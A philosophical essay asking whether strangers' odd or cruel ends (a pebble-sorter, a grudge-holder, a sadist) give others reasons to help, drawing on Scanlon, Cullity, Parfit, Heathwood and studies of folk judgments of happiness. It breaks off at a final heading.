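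The example is most convincing when one person's claim competes with another's. If a neighbour has an hour to spare, he should help someone get a meal before he helps the sorter with her sacks, however passionate she is. But suppose the sorter has skipped lunch to buy pebbles, and the neighbour can bring her either soup or another sack. Her interest in soup is more urgent by Scanlon's standard, but it would be odd for him to bring soup for that reason when she has told him she would rather have the pebbles. Urgency is a better guide to whom to help than to which of a person's own interests to serve.

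Scanlon was not satisfied with his own case for the objective standard. He wrote that the reasons for using one "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". They could be circular if food counts as more urgent than monuments because people owe each other food but not monuments. Urgency then can't also explain why they owe each other food.

He considered two accounts of urgency. It might reflect which interests really are most important, but then someone has to defend a list of important interests to a man who puts his god first. Or it might be a convention, the best standard that people with very different preferences could all accept for settling their claims. The second account has an advantage, since everyone needs to eat but few people want any particular monument. But the believer has to concede more than his neighbours, because the agreed standard ranks highest the things they already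 want.

If stronger desires gave people stronger claims on our help, those who cared immoderately about their projects would be entitled to more of everyone's time, and those who had learned to be content with little would be entitled to less. This is another reason against the subjective standard, but because it is about fairness, it may not remove the circularity from Scanlon's argument.

Bruenig, in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the monument example to argue that governments should provide welfare as food or housing instead of cash. He thinks society owes people cash transfers in the same way that it owes them their other income, and he denies that the transfers are aid. He argues that if spending income on a monument is wrong, it is just as wrong for the rich, and the government should ban it for everyone. He makes an exception for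 people who are mentally unfit to manage their spending.

Bruenig has a good point about cash, but it doesn't show that Scanlon is wrong about urgency. The man may spend his wages on marble for his monument, and nobody has grounds to stop him, even though he has only a weak claim to other people's help with it. But he can't demand a larger income than his neighbours on the ground that marble is expensive and he cares about it more than food. A government could base its payments on the cost of a decent diet and a place to live, pay them in cash, and accept that some of the money will go on marble.

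Kant's exception for things people have a right to leads to the same result. If Bruenig is right that the money already belongs to the man, nobody may withhold it because of what he will buy. But the neighbour with an hour to spare may reasonably ask what it is for, since nobody else has a right to that hour.

### What friends owe

Nagel made an exception for friends and family. He thought they have a special obligation to promote each other's projects. Korsgaard goes a little further. She wants her friends' ambitions to succeed simply because her friends want them to, and not only because success would make them happy. She thinks this is why people entrust their deathbed wishes to those who love them. She may still oppose an ambition that would make a friend miserable, but even then she gives it some weight against his happiness.

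In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan developed a similar idea into an account of love. She contrasts the benefactor view, on which loving someone means promoting that person's good, with her own shared-ends view, on which it means taking part in that person's ends. Suppose the sorter's sister thinks the pebbles are making the sorter lonely. As a benefactor, she will look for whatever would most improve the sorter's life, and may try to find her a choir to join. If she shares the sorter's ends, she will sit on the porch and help with the sorting by holding a tray.

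"Sharing" here is closer to wholehearted help, since the sister would stop if the sorter lost interest. Korsgaard describes how it can deepen when one person explains what is good about stamps or mountains and the other comes to see it and takes up the end as her own. She thinks this is how people with the same enthusiasm form communities with obligations to one another.

Ebels-Duggan objects that the benefactor view doesn't suit adults who love each other as equals. A benefactor keeps the authority to decide what is good for the other person, as a parent does with a small child. Two benefactors would also get in each other's way. If each sister cared only about the other's good, one would keep offering to give up her evening and the other would keep refusing.

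A defender of the benefactor view can answer that part of the sorter's good is running her own life, so a wise benefactor will often hold the tray too. But the sister would still be helping for the sorter's good, and the sorter might reasonably be hurt to learn that her sister's help was a kind of therapy for her.

But the shared-ends view doesn't easily explain why we should help people with things they neglect. If the sorter doesn't care about her health and ignores a lump on her neck, her sister should make a fuss, though she can hardly be sharing an end that the sorter doesn't have. Babies need love before they have any real ends. People can also take only a limited part in something that looks completely pointless to them. After a few hours on the porch, the sister may be taking part without any real interest, and the sorter will probably notice.

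In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts place Ebels-Duggan and David Velleman among philosophers who separate love from seeking another's good. Velleman thinks love is an attitude towards a person and doesn't aim at any result. Ebels-Duggan's view differs from his because someone who shares the sorter's ends does want a result, which is for the pebbles to get sorted.

White argues in *Love First* that love responds to a person's well-being and also to her choices, ends and projects. This makes sense of a sister who holds the tray and insists on a doctor's appointment, although it doesn't settle whether well-being or choices should give way when they conflict. White also argues that an ordinary person could love all human beings in general, without having each of them in mind, but shouldn't, because this would rule out ever acting on the special love for family and friends. People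 should instead come as close to this general love as they can, which means at least respecting everyone, including strangers. If respect is an approximation of love, it would be surprising if the sorter's ends carried no weight for the man walking past her steps.

### A mountain that hikers could avoid

People can also respond to a stranger's end by not interfering with it, which is normally much easier than helping. Harman (2007), in *Sacred mountains and beloved fetuses*, describes a tribe that worships a mountain. Its members believe that the mountain protects them and that any human presence on it harms it. There are other mountains nearby to hike, but the sacred one is slightly more enjoyable, and a group of hikers who know all this decide to climb it. Harman thinks that the tribe's worship gives the hikers some reason not to, even if the tribe will never find out. She also believes,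 though she doesn't argue for it, that this reason is strong enough that they should not climb.

Our reason to help could come from the mountain or from the people who worship it. If it comes from the mountain, worship must have given the mountain moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters in its own right. A car has no moral status, since damaging it is wrong only because of the effect on its owner. Mary Anne Warren, whose definition of moral status Harman uses, held that it is difficult to respect people without respecting, to some degree, the things they hold sacred.

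Harman rejects this explanation because it would also let abortion protesters give a fetus moral status by loving it. In her example, Nina, whose contraception has failed, walks into an abortion clinic past protesters who shout that they love her baby. They are sincere and will mourn. Harman assumes that a fetus that isn't yet conscious has no moral status, and that strangers can't give it any by loving it. She then looks for a difference between the protesters and the tribe. The protesters' feelings are just as strong, and some of them have built their lives around the cause. Far more is at stake for Nina than for the hikers, but that could only give Nina stronger reasons on her side. It couldn't explain why worship would confer moral status and love wouldn't. Harman concludes that neither love nor worship ever confers moral status.

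She recognises that many readers will reject the assumption about fetuses. But people who believe that a fetus has moral status usually think it would have the same status if nobody loved it, so they have little reason to want that status to come from love.

On Harman's own account, the hikers have a reason not to hike on the mountain because doing so is bad for the worshippers. She compares the tribe to a wife whose husband has a long affair that she never discovers. Her life seems worse for it, although she doesn't feel any worse. Some theories of welfare deny that her life is worse, and people who accept those theories need another explanation of the hikers' reason.

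The protesters pose a problem, because they want something just as much as the tribe does. So does Sally, a married woman who becomes fascinated by a student in her local video shop. She knows she will never speak to him, but hopes he stays single for life. It isn't bad for Sally if he falls in love. But if Ellen spends her life raising money for famine relief and the famine ends after her death, that seems good for her. Harman suggests that people's projects can make distant things part of their lives, but that strangers have a veto when a project concerns a central part of the strangers' own lives. The student would reject Sally's interest in him, and Nina rejects the protesters' interest in her pregnancy. Starving people should not reject Ellen's help, so their actual attitude to it makes no difference. The hikers get no veto over the tribe, because where they go for a walk isn't central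 to their lives.

This account handles the cases well, but what the tribe loses is less clear. Its members want nobody to hike on the mountain because they believe that hiking harms it. If the mountain has no well-being, hiking doesn't harm it, and the thing they care about most is safe. They do have the desire Harman relies on, that nobody hike there, but if they have it only because of a mistake, frustrating it seems no worse for them than giving the man who wants gin a glass of water when his bottle contains petrol. The account is stronger if keeping the mountain empty has become part of how they worship, as it may well have after generations, because then the hikers are spoiling something the tribe is actually doing.

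An explanation along Korsgaard's lines would be that the hikers treat what the tribe cares about as if it counted for nothing, whether or not the climb does any harm. They know that the tribe has built a way of life around the mountain and that another good walk is an hour away, but they climb the mountain anyway. Similarly, suppose a man on a beach finds that the sorter has laid out her greys in a long line to dry, and he could go round them with a few extra steps. He has a reason to go round even if he can't imagine what they are for. He would have much less reason to say yes if she asked him to stay for the afternoon and help her with the greens.

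## Do immoral ends count for nothing, or are they outweighed?

The man with the grudge learns that his former friend will give a speech at a wedding. He wants a lift there so that he can read out an old letter that will humiliate the friend. Nobody should drive him, but a neighbour with an empty seat in her car could explain her refusal in two ways. She may think that his wish gives her a small reason to take him, as most people's wish for a lift would, but that the friend's claim not to be humiliated is far stronger. Or she may think that his cruel purpose stops his wish from giving her any reason to take him, so the friend's claim has nothing to outweigh.

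In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) gave the first kind of answer about pleasure. He considered a man who acts from malice or envy and enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. "Even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good," he wrote. Until it has bad consequences, he thought, it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense. On this view, the only reasons against the lift are the friend's misery and whatever else follows from the scene.

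Kant seems to belong on the other side, since the duty to make other people's ends one's own covers only ends that are not immoral. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that duties of this kind are first of all duties to have certain ends. Someone who follows Kant therefore decides which ends to take up before deciding how much to do for each, and never takes up the grudge. But Kant's condition limits a duty, and people can have a reason to do something they have no duty to do, so the condition alone doesn't tell us whether the neighbour has some slight reason to offer the lift.

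### When pleasure stops being a reason

Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one setting and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The sadist's pleasure is the usual example. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy describes a boy, Little Joe, who squashes worms for fun. Normally, a person's enjoyment of an act counts in favour of it. Dancy thinks Joe's enjoyment counts against squashing the worms, which is a stronger claim than that it counts for nothing.

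Other philosophers reply that pleasure only seems to count for some acts and against others because people describe their reasons carelessly. Stated in full, a woman's reason for going to the pub is that she would enjoy it innocently, and the sadist never had a reason like that. Cullity (2002) disagrees in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*. He thinks that a reason must be something a rational person could give herself to explain what she is doing, and that explanations leave out whatever is normal. Suppose birds eat the grapes in a vineyard. They might have left the grapes alone if the trees nearby had flowered, but those trees never flower before the harvest, so nobody would explain the damage by saying that they failed to flower. Likewise, the woman's reason is just that the pub would be fun, and the innocence of the fun is a background condition.

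Cullity calls considerations like this presumptive reasons, which are pro tanto reasons unless something undermines them. There is normally a reason not to lie, but he thinks there is none when a murderer comes to the door asking where his victim is. Enjoyment similarly stops counting as a reason when it is directed at something a good person would have reason to avoid, such as harm to others. Unlike Dancy, Cullity doesn't think every reason can change with context in this way. He thinks that making people suffer for one's own enjoyment always counts against an act, even if the victim is a megalomaniac whose suffering is needed to save the world. Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, similarly finds it hard to believe that causing a non-rational being to suffer could ever fail to count against an act, which would include Joe's worms if worms can suffer.

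Most participants in this debate assume that sadistic enjoyment is no reason for anything, and they disagree about how best to describe that. Bentham would have rejected the assumption, so we need other cases to decide between him and Dancy.

### Three tests

| | If stronger reasons outweigh the sadist's pleasure | If its cruelty disables it | If it counts against the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal harms is unavoidable, and he would enjoy the first | choose the first | his pleasure doesn't affect the choice | choose the second |
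| More and more sadists watch | the case for the harm gets stronger | it stays the same | it gets weaker |
| Someone prevents the harm | there may be something to regret | there is nothing to regret on his account | it is good that he missed it |

Suppose a dentist has one dose of anaesthetic left and two patients who need equally painful extractions. A man in the waiting room would love to hear the first patient cry out, and doesn't care about the second. Neither patient will ever know this. If the man's pleasure gives the dentist even a tiny reason, it breaks the tie, so she should give the dose to the second patient and let the first one scream. Most people would surely tell her to toss a coin instead. Some would want her to give the dose to the first patient, to deny the man his pleasure.

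A follower of Bentham can answer that this isn't a real tie, because a dentist who lets the first patient suffer to amuse somebody is using him as entertainment, which would be an extra wrong even if the amusement were good. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't cover an example in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* (Law 2008). One superhero never hurts criminals more than he must, but enjoys hurting them. A second does the same things without enjoying them. Neither picks a victim for anyone's amusement, yet if the pleasure adds to the sadistic superhero's well-being, a utilitarian has to say that his world is the better one. Law finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but it is less shocking than the dentist's choice would be. The tie-break is therefore stronger evidence that we shouldn't act for the sake of a sadist's pleasure than that the pleasure is worthless.

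Suppose that in the crowd test the victim's suffering has weight *V*, each spectator's pleasure has weight *s*, and the weights add up. Letting the suffering continue is then better once there are more than *V*/*s* spectators. If a pain exactly balances the amusement of 10,000 people, the amusement of 10,001 outweighs it. Law argues that the large numbers only make it easier to see what was already objectionable about counting one sadist's pleasure. In an example that he credits to Joss Walker, several men commit a rape. Law grants that their pleasure could never outweigh the victim's suffering, but on a utilitarian view each extra man's pleasure still counts slightly in the rape's favour, whereas it seems that the more men take part, the worse it is.

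Adding spectators whom the victim never finds out about is a cleaner test than adding attackers, who commit further wrongs and do further harm. But even with spectators, people may be troubled partly by the adding up of many people's pleasures. Suppose the dentist could fetch more anaesthetic only by interrupting a concert that 10,001 people are enjoying. Anyone who thinks she should interrupt it objects to trading one person's agony for many small pleasures, whether or not the pleasures are cruel. A defender of the outweighing answer can object too, since one can give weight to an end without thinking that different people's reasons add up. Still, the two audiences seem different, because a bigger concert audience makes the interruption slightly more of a pity, while a bigger crowd of gloating spectators doesn't seem to make it any more of a pity to stop the pain.

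When one reason outweighs another, we sometimes still owe something to the person who lost out. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital should apologise, and perhaps buy the next lunch. The neighbour who refuses to drive the grudge-holder to the wedding owes him no apology, but that doesn't show that the grudge-holder's wish had no weight. People owe compensation to those who had a claim on them, and many ordinary reasons give nobody a claim. A comedian who drops a funny joke because it would embarrass someone owes the audience nothing, even though the joke's being funny was a reason to tell it.

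Regret is a better test, because people can regret the loss of something good that nobody was entitled to. Law imagines a sadist who walks past a public torture session without noticing it, and argues that he is worse off than another sadist who sees and enjoys it. Whether or not Law is right about their welfare, it is hard to feel sorry that the first sadist missed the session. That may be only because we dislike him. But if his lost pleasure were worth regretting, there should be some reason to give him a harmless substitute, such as a session that he believes is real but is staged by actors.

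### A sadist with no victims

In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart (1973) gave an extreme case of the harmless substitute. He imagined a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted by the thought. As a utilitarian, Smart preferred this universe both to one with no conscious beings and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves about it, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

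Smart admitted that it is hard not to find the sadist repugnant, but he thought he could explain why. If a child got an electric shock every time he tasted cheese, he would come to find cheese disgusting. In the same way, people learn to recoil from sadism because actual sadists almost always do harm, and they still recoil from the one sadist who can't hurt anybody. The word "bad" makes this mistake easier, because people use it both for things they dislike for their own sake and for things whose effects they dislike.

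He was arguing against G. E. Moore (1903), who asked readers of *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, to imagine a universe consisting only of minds absorbed in cruelty or lust. Moore thought this would be far worse than no universe at all. He denied that cruelty is bad only because of the pain that cruel people enjoy contemplating. He thought that things get worse if the pain stays the same and the delight increases, and he found cruelty just as odious when the pain is imaginary. In his view, the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so adding pleasure to a cruel state of mind can make it more vile.

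Smart's explanation may be true, but he gives no evidence that the repugnance is only conditioned. People could dislike cruelty in itself and also know that it does harm. Moore's view is also hard to accept. He held that pain, unlike pleasure, which makes an evil state of mind worse as a whole, makes it better if the pain isn't too intense, and he thought this might justify retributive punishment. By the same reasoning, the deluded sadist's universe would be better if he had a mild toothache. It seems more plausible that his delight has no value and that a toothache would still be bad for him.

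Smart didn't think the disagreement mattered much, because he thought there were enough other reasons to abhor sadism in every actual case. That is true of the wedding, but suppose a neighbour could keep the grudge-holder happy by hiring actors to stage the humiliation for him, without making him any more dangerous. On Smart's view, the grudge-holder's pleasure would be a reason to hire them. If that pleasure is worth nothing, the neighbour has no reason to hire them, except perhaps to keep him away from the real wedding.

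### A coat that belongs to someone else

It is tempting to say that cruel pleasures are worthless because it is wrong to pursue them. In a reply to Law, Playford, in *No, It Isn't*, concedes that this doesn't follow: that people may not pursue a pleasure needn't tell us whether the pleasure itself is good. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, has an argument that avoids the problem, because it relies only on what it would be wrong to have. It begins with a man who is cold:

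1. A warm coat would be good for the man, but it belongs to someone else, and it would be wrong for him to have it.
2. So when he takes all the reasons into account, he may not act on his interest in having the coat.
3. If he may not act on that interest, nobody else may act on it for him, unless there is some morally relevant difference between them.
4. Such a difference would have to be a further fact that gives the other person a reason to help, and that fact would justify helping, rather than the man's interest in the coat.
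5. So his interest in the coat cannot be what makes it anyone's duty to get it for him.

Cullity thinks there is still a reason for the man to have the coat. In a 2004 book he claimed that such interests can't count in favour of the acts that promote them, but he now gives the coat as a counterexample. His new conclusion is only about what can ground a duty, so people can accept it whichever answer they give about the grudge. Even if the grudge-holder's wish gives his neighbour a slight reason to drive him, it can't give her a duty to do so. Cullity allows that there can be a duty to take part in something wrong. Oskar Schindler collaborated with the SS, and he may have had a duty to do so because of the lives he could save.

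Cullity applies the principle to the duty to save strangers' lives. If a comfortable woman must save a stranger's life whenever it takes only a small sacrifice, she must keep doing so day after day, until she has no time or money left for a life of her own. Cullity argues that this conclusion undermines the duties it starts from. It may also be wrong not to bother passing on a message that would reunite someone with an old friend or stop him from missing a flight. Even the duty to save a life depends on the friendships, projects and enjoyments that make the life worth living for the person who has it. By the principle, interests in these goods can ground duties only if pursuing them is permissible. Cullity thinks that if it is permissible for other people, it is permissible for the woman too, so she cannot have a duty, built up from small sacrifices, to give them all up.

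Defenders of extreme demands can reply that friendship and music are not wrong in themselves, but that spending money on them is wrong while people are dying. Cullity answers that this makes no difference to his principle. Comfort is not wrong in itself either, but if a man can get comfortable only by breaking a serious promise, his interest in comfort gives nobody a duty to help him break it.

A better reply distinguishes the rich from the poor. Someone who has just escaped starvation has nothing to give away, so she does no wrong by spending her evenings with friends, whereas a rich man could be saving lives. Her interests could therefore give him a duty to save her even if it is wrong for him to spend his own evenings at the opera. Cullity can object that well-off people seem to have duties to each other too. Anyone who makes this reply has to deny, for example, that we must ever help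 a well-off traveller, for his own sake, to catch a flight. Cullity expects most people to find this hard to believe, though he grants that he hasn't proved that these ordinary duties are real. But someone who already thinks he should give most of his income to strangers may be willing to accept that he owes well-off people less help.

### What is left of a thief's hunger

The man in Cullity's example wants something that would be all right if the coat were his own. A hungry man who steals a loaf is similar. He should give it back, and nobody has a duty to help him get away with it, but his hunger is still as good a reason to feed him as it was before the theft. A passer-by who buys him soup is responding to that reason. The same is true if the pebble-sorter starts filling her sacks at night from somebody's gravel drive. Her neighbours should make her return the gravel, but they still have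 whatever reason they had before to tell her about a free supply at the quarry.

The thief's hunger also seems to bear on the theft itself. Suppose nobody will give him food, and he has not eaten for one day, then for three. The case for letting him take the loaf gets stronger as he gets hungrier, and eventually many people would say it isn't wrong to take it. If the wrongness of stealing had stopped his hunger from counting as a reason, it is hard to see how getting hungrier could help his case. It makes more sense to say that his hunger always counted in favour of taking the loaf, and that the baker's claim outweighed it until the thief became desperate.

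The grudge-holder's wish does not work like this. He may want the scene at the wedding more than anything he has ever wanted, but that doesn't weaken the case for the neighbour's refusal. Bentham could answer that the friend's suffering would outweigh one man's longing. That would explain why the neighbour should still refuse, but not why the longing seems to make no difference at all. Cullity's earlier account explains this better: the grudge-holder wants the harm itself, whereas the thief does harm in order to eat.

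Many immoral ends come mixed with innocent ones. A boy may join his friends in tormenting an old man mainly because they are the only friends he has. His wish for company still gives people a reason to invite him somewhere else, but no reason to drop him off at the old man's house. Besides the humiliation, the grudge-holder may want somebody to admit that his friend once treated him badly. If so, his neighbour has some reason to hear him out, which she could do at home on the afternoon of the wedding.

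## Is anyone better off for satisfying a worthless or cruel desire?

The neighbour who refuses to drive the grudge-holder to the wedding may wonder whether she has made him worse off. She might believe that people should promote each other's well-being rather than help with whatever others want. On this view, if the scene at the wedding would have done him no good, his wish carries no weight, and she doesn't need to compare it with his friend's misery. By the same reasoning, if a day of sorting does the pebble-sorter no good, benevolence gives nobody a reason to carry her sacks.

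Parfit divided theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the one that makes her happiest. Desire theorists hold that getting what they want is good in itself for people. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most of them think satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, moral goodness and the development of one's abilities. His examples of bad things include being deceived, losing one's liberty and enjoying sadistic pleasure.

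| Theory | The sorter gets her pebbles sorted | The grudge-holder humiliates his friend |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | good for her as far as she enjoys it | good for him as far as he enjoys it |
| Desire theory | good for her because she wants it | good for him because he wants it |
| Objective list | good for her as far as it involves something on the list | bad for him, if sadistic pleasure is on the list of bad things |

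Only an objective list theory distinguishes between the two of them, and what it implies for the sorter depends on what the list includes. Parfit thought any plausible list would include pleasure. If it also includes achievement, we have to decide how much of an achievement sorting pebbles is. *The Elements of Well-Being* follows Thomas Hurka in ranking extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, though a narrow one may do a person more good by bringing her pleasure or friends. Telling apart forty shades of grey is difficult but very narrow, so by this standard it probably does her some good, though less than solving a hard problem in mathematics would.

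### Strangers and absent children

On the simplest desire theory, satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life go better. Parfit rejected this theory because of a case usually called the stranger on the train. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. The theory implies that this makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

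Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, and calls the result the Success Theory. But almost any desire can be worded to sound as if it were about one's own life. An exiled father who cannot contact his children might say that he wants to live the life of a man whose children do well. Parfit answers that this desire is not really about the father's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but the cut is not an event in Confucius's life. So on the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of the children and the father never hears of it, his own life has not gone worse.

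The case is different if the father worked hard at being a good parent and his mistakes ruin his children's lives, because he has then failed at something he was trying to do. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should say this makes his life worse, even if he never learns of it or it happens after his death.

If the grudge-holder only wants his friend humiliated, by anyone, anywhere, he is like Parfit hoping for the stranger's recovery. A waiter in another country could satisfy the desire by making a fool of the friend, but the man's own life would be no different, so the restriction excludes it. If he wants to humiliate the friend himself, he is more like the father. Reading out the letter at the wedding would be a success in his life, so the restriction doesn't exclude that desire.

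Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests a different restriction, that a desire bears on a person's welfare only if she has it for her own sake. If a mother wants her child to win a prize only for the child's sake, that desire doesn't bear on her welfare. This restriction might exclude some cruel desires, since a spiteful man may want his enemy ruined without wanting it for his own sake or anybody else's. But Barrett treats worthless desires as a separate problem, and a pebble sorter's desire passes his test if she wants her pebbles sorted for her own sake.

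### The contented terrorist

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a desire theory that doesn't exclude desires for being silly or vile. It counts only basic desires, and a person must still want the thing when she gets it. If *s* stands for the strength of each desire she satisfies and *f* for the strength of each one she fails to satisfy, her welfare is:

*W* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + ...) − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + ...)

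Many desires that seem to refute this theory are bad for people to satisfy only because of the consequences. In one of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Suppose his thirst has strength 5 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 30. If he drinks, the total is 5 − 30 = −25. If he doesn't, it is −5, because his thirst is frustrated. The theory therefore implies that drinking is bad for him overall, although quenching his thirst is good in itself. Similarly, the scene at the wedding could be bad for the grudge-holder on this theory if he lost all his other friends because of it.

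Heathwood discusses Fred Feldman's example of a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and succeeds without ever suffering for it himself. Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they also judge lives by their virtue, dignity and achievement, and by those standards the terrorist's life is dreadful. He adds that people are outraged partly because it is unjust for such a horrible man to do well, and that a theory that said he was doing badly could not explain this.

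The outrage suggests that the terrorist is getting something he doesn't deserve, but it is weaker evidence that what he gets is good for him. People might be just as angry at his enjoyment even if they thought, as some objective-list theorists do, that such enjoyment is bad for the person who has it.

Heathwood gives a similar and convincing answer about Rawls's grass-counter, whose life lacks excellence but who would be harmed if somebody stopped him counting. *Faring Well and Getting What You Want* supports this answer with the example of someone who has an amazing talent for basketball but finds the game boring and gets nothing out of it. Playing superbly would do that person little good, so a person can excel at something without benefiting much from it.

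But a bored basketball player shows only that excellence isn't enough. Parfit ends his discussion with a view on which both sides are half right. What is good for people is to have such things as knowledge, love, rational activity and the awareness of beauty, while strongly wanting them. Either without the other may have little or no value. On this view the terrorist gains nothing, and the sorter gains little unless her sorting counts as rational activity or she sees real beauty in the stones. The compromise is attractive, but a hot bath seems to do a tired man good even though he isn't learning anything or loving anyone.

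Someone who dislikes Heathwood's verdicts could count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. That would deal with the polluted river, but a fully informed person can still have cruel desires. Parfit imagines a man who knows all the alternatives and would still most prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as he can. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, considered defining a person's good by informed desires, but rejected that definition in favor of what the person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Anyone who follows him has to say which desires are in harmony with reason, and the answer may look much like an objective list.

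Parfit's addiction case, which Heathwood leaves aside, seems harder for him than the terrorist case. Parfit offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. Every morning she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and she will always have one available. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and she would mildly prefer not to be an addict. If the craving has strength 10 and her wish to be free of it has strength 3, each day adds 7 to her welfare on Heathwood's formula. The formula therefore implies that Parfit has done her a favour, which hardly anyone would believe.

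We can't exclude every desire that people would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have her desire for it to stop, and that desire surely counts. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or a large part of it, as a whole. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug. Counting only global preferences also explains why Radio Man gains nothing by turning on one radio after another, unless he wants a life like that. But global preferences can still be worthless or cruel, since the sorter may well want a life that includes sorting pebbles, and a man can want his life as a whole to have been lived for revenge.

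### Finishing what one started

A goal, unlike a mere wish, is something a person works towards, and achieving it may benefit her in a way that getting a wish does not. Keller (2004) thinks it does, whatever the goal is worth. He rejects the view that achieving a goal is good for a person only when the thing achieved would have been good for her anyway. He agrees that someone whose goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel would be better off failing, but thinks that if she succeeds she is better off in one respect and much worse off in others.

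Imagine two women who have each spent years sorting the same number of pebbles and die in their sleep on the same night, believing that they have finished. One has, but a cat has knocked over the other's trays without her knowing. It is natural to think that the first woman's life went slightly better, even if one sees no point in sorting pebbles. The same judgment is less natural in a case of revenge. Suppose a man with a grudge posts a letter that will ruin his friend, then dies, and the post office loses the letter. Few people would feel that he had missed out. Keller can reply that they dislike the man too much to judge fairly.

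Portmore, in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, uses the name "Achievement View" for the general idea that achieving a goal can add to a person's welfare beyond what the goal's object or the pursuit of it adds. He disputes Keller's claim that the benefit depends on how much effort the person put in. On Keller's account, a man who spent twenty years planning to humiliate someone would gain more from succeeding than a man who did it with little effort. That may follow from valuing achievement, but it is strange to say that he is better off because he worked harder at being cruel.

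Richard Kraut is among the philosophers who think that defective desires refute the theory Heathwood defends. In a case of Kraut's from 1994, as Heathwood describes it, a man feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants to punish himself with an arduous, boring and insignificant job. He gets the job and is miserable. It seems plain that getting what he wanted was bad for him.

Keller can agree that the job was bad for him overall, so the disagreement is about whether his success did him any good at all. One test is to compare him with an equally miserable man who ended up in the same job by accident. The guilty man may seem slightly better off, since he is at least living as he thinks he should, but that could be because atonement is worth something, which would fit Kraut's view better than Keller's. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses a position between theirs,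 on which it is good for people to achieve goals with which they strongly and stably identify. This would exclude a passing urge to eat gravel but could include a grudge that a man identified with all his life.

A simpler version of Kraut's case makes Heathwood's formula contradict itself. Suppose a man's only desire, of strength 10, is to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has what he wants, so his welfare is +10 and he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, he lacks what he wants, so his welfare is −10 and he is badly off. Nobody has only one desire, but a theory of welfare should probably be able to describe such a man.

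### Do people think a wicked person can be happy?

Philippa Foot denied that a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoyed his work in a death camp could really be happy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert sees nothing wrong with the sentence "After a day spent killing his parents, Frank was happy." *True Happiness*, by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, investigates which view is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "happy."

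They wrote short descriptions of people such as a nurse, a janitor and an uncle. In their main comparisons, the person feels good, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with life in both versions, but leads a morally good life in one and a morally bad life in the other. The nurse, for example, either cares for sick children or harms them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person "is happy".

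| What participants judged | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|
| "Is happy", after reading one description (269 people) | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| "Is happy", after reading both versions (184 people) | 6.48 | 5.63 |
| "Is happy", in a separate study | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| "Feels good", in the same separate study | 6.60 | 6.57 |
| "Is happy", where the lives differed morally | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| "Is happy", where they differed in things like wealth or job | 6.49 | 6.20 |

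The participants in the first two rows included many academics, and the experts on happiness among them answered much as everyone else did. The third and fourth rows come from a study of 203 people and suggest that participants didn't simply imagine the wicked person feeling worse. The last two rows come from a study of 400 people. When participants knew nothing about the person's feelings, being poor or having a terrible job lowered the rating from 5.76 to 2.57. Once they knew the person was content, the difference almost vanished and was not statistically significant. The moral difference also shrank, but it stayed large.

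Dislike of wicked people doesn't seem to explain the results either. In another study, 201 people rated either a shallow liar or a violent white supremacist, both of them content. They rated the white supremacist higher, 5.74 to 5.23. Phillips and colleagues suggest that his life may seem to have more meaning. They conclude that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of happiness, though they don't think scientists should change their definition to match.

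Participants' explanations leave it unclear whether morality directly affected their judgments. In about 48% of the explanations, people who had read both versions said that the two people felt differently, although the descriptions gave them the same feelings. They cited morality as a direct factor in only about 22%. Some readers may have assumed that a nurse who harms sick children must be disturbed, even though the story describes her as cheerful. *The Good in Happiness* (2014) offers another interpretation, that being happy means having positive psychological states that are good to have. On that view, participants might have been judging the nurse's pleasure rather than her life as a whole.

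Most of the ratings for bad lives were also well above the midpoint of 4. On average, people were less willing to call the wicked nurse happy, but they still tended to agree that she was.

None of this directly tests Heathwood's claim that the terrorist is well off, because happiness and welfare may be different things. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited* describes a study in which Dan Haybron told people about a man who believes his life is going well when everything in it is going catastrophically wrong. Participants called him happy but denied that he had well-being. Even a survey about welfare would show only what people believe about it, and they could be wrong.

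The experiments are more useful as a warning about intuitions. They suggest that moral disapproval can lower people's judgment of how well someone is doing even when they agree about how he feels. The ratings fit two explanations. Heathwood could say that this effect is why the terrorist seems badly off, and Foot could say that people are correctly noticing that a wicked life can't be a happy one.

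### A cake for Iago

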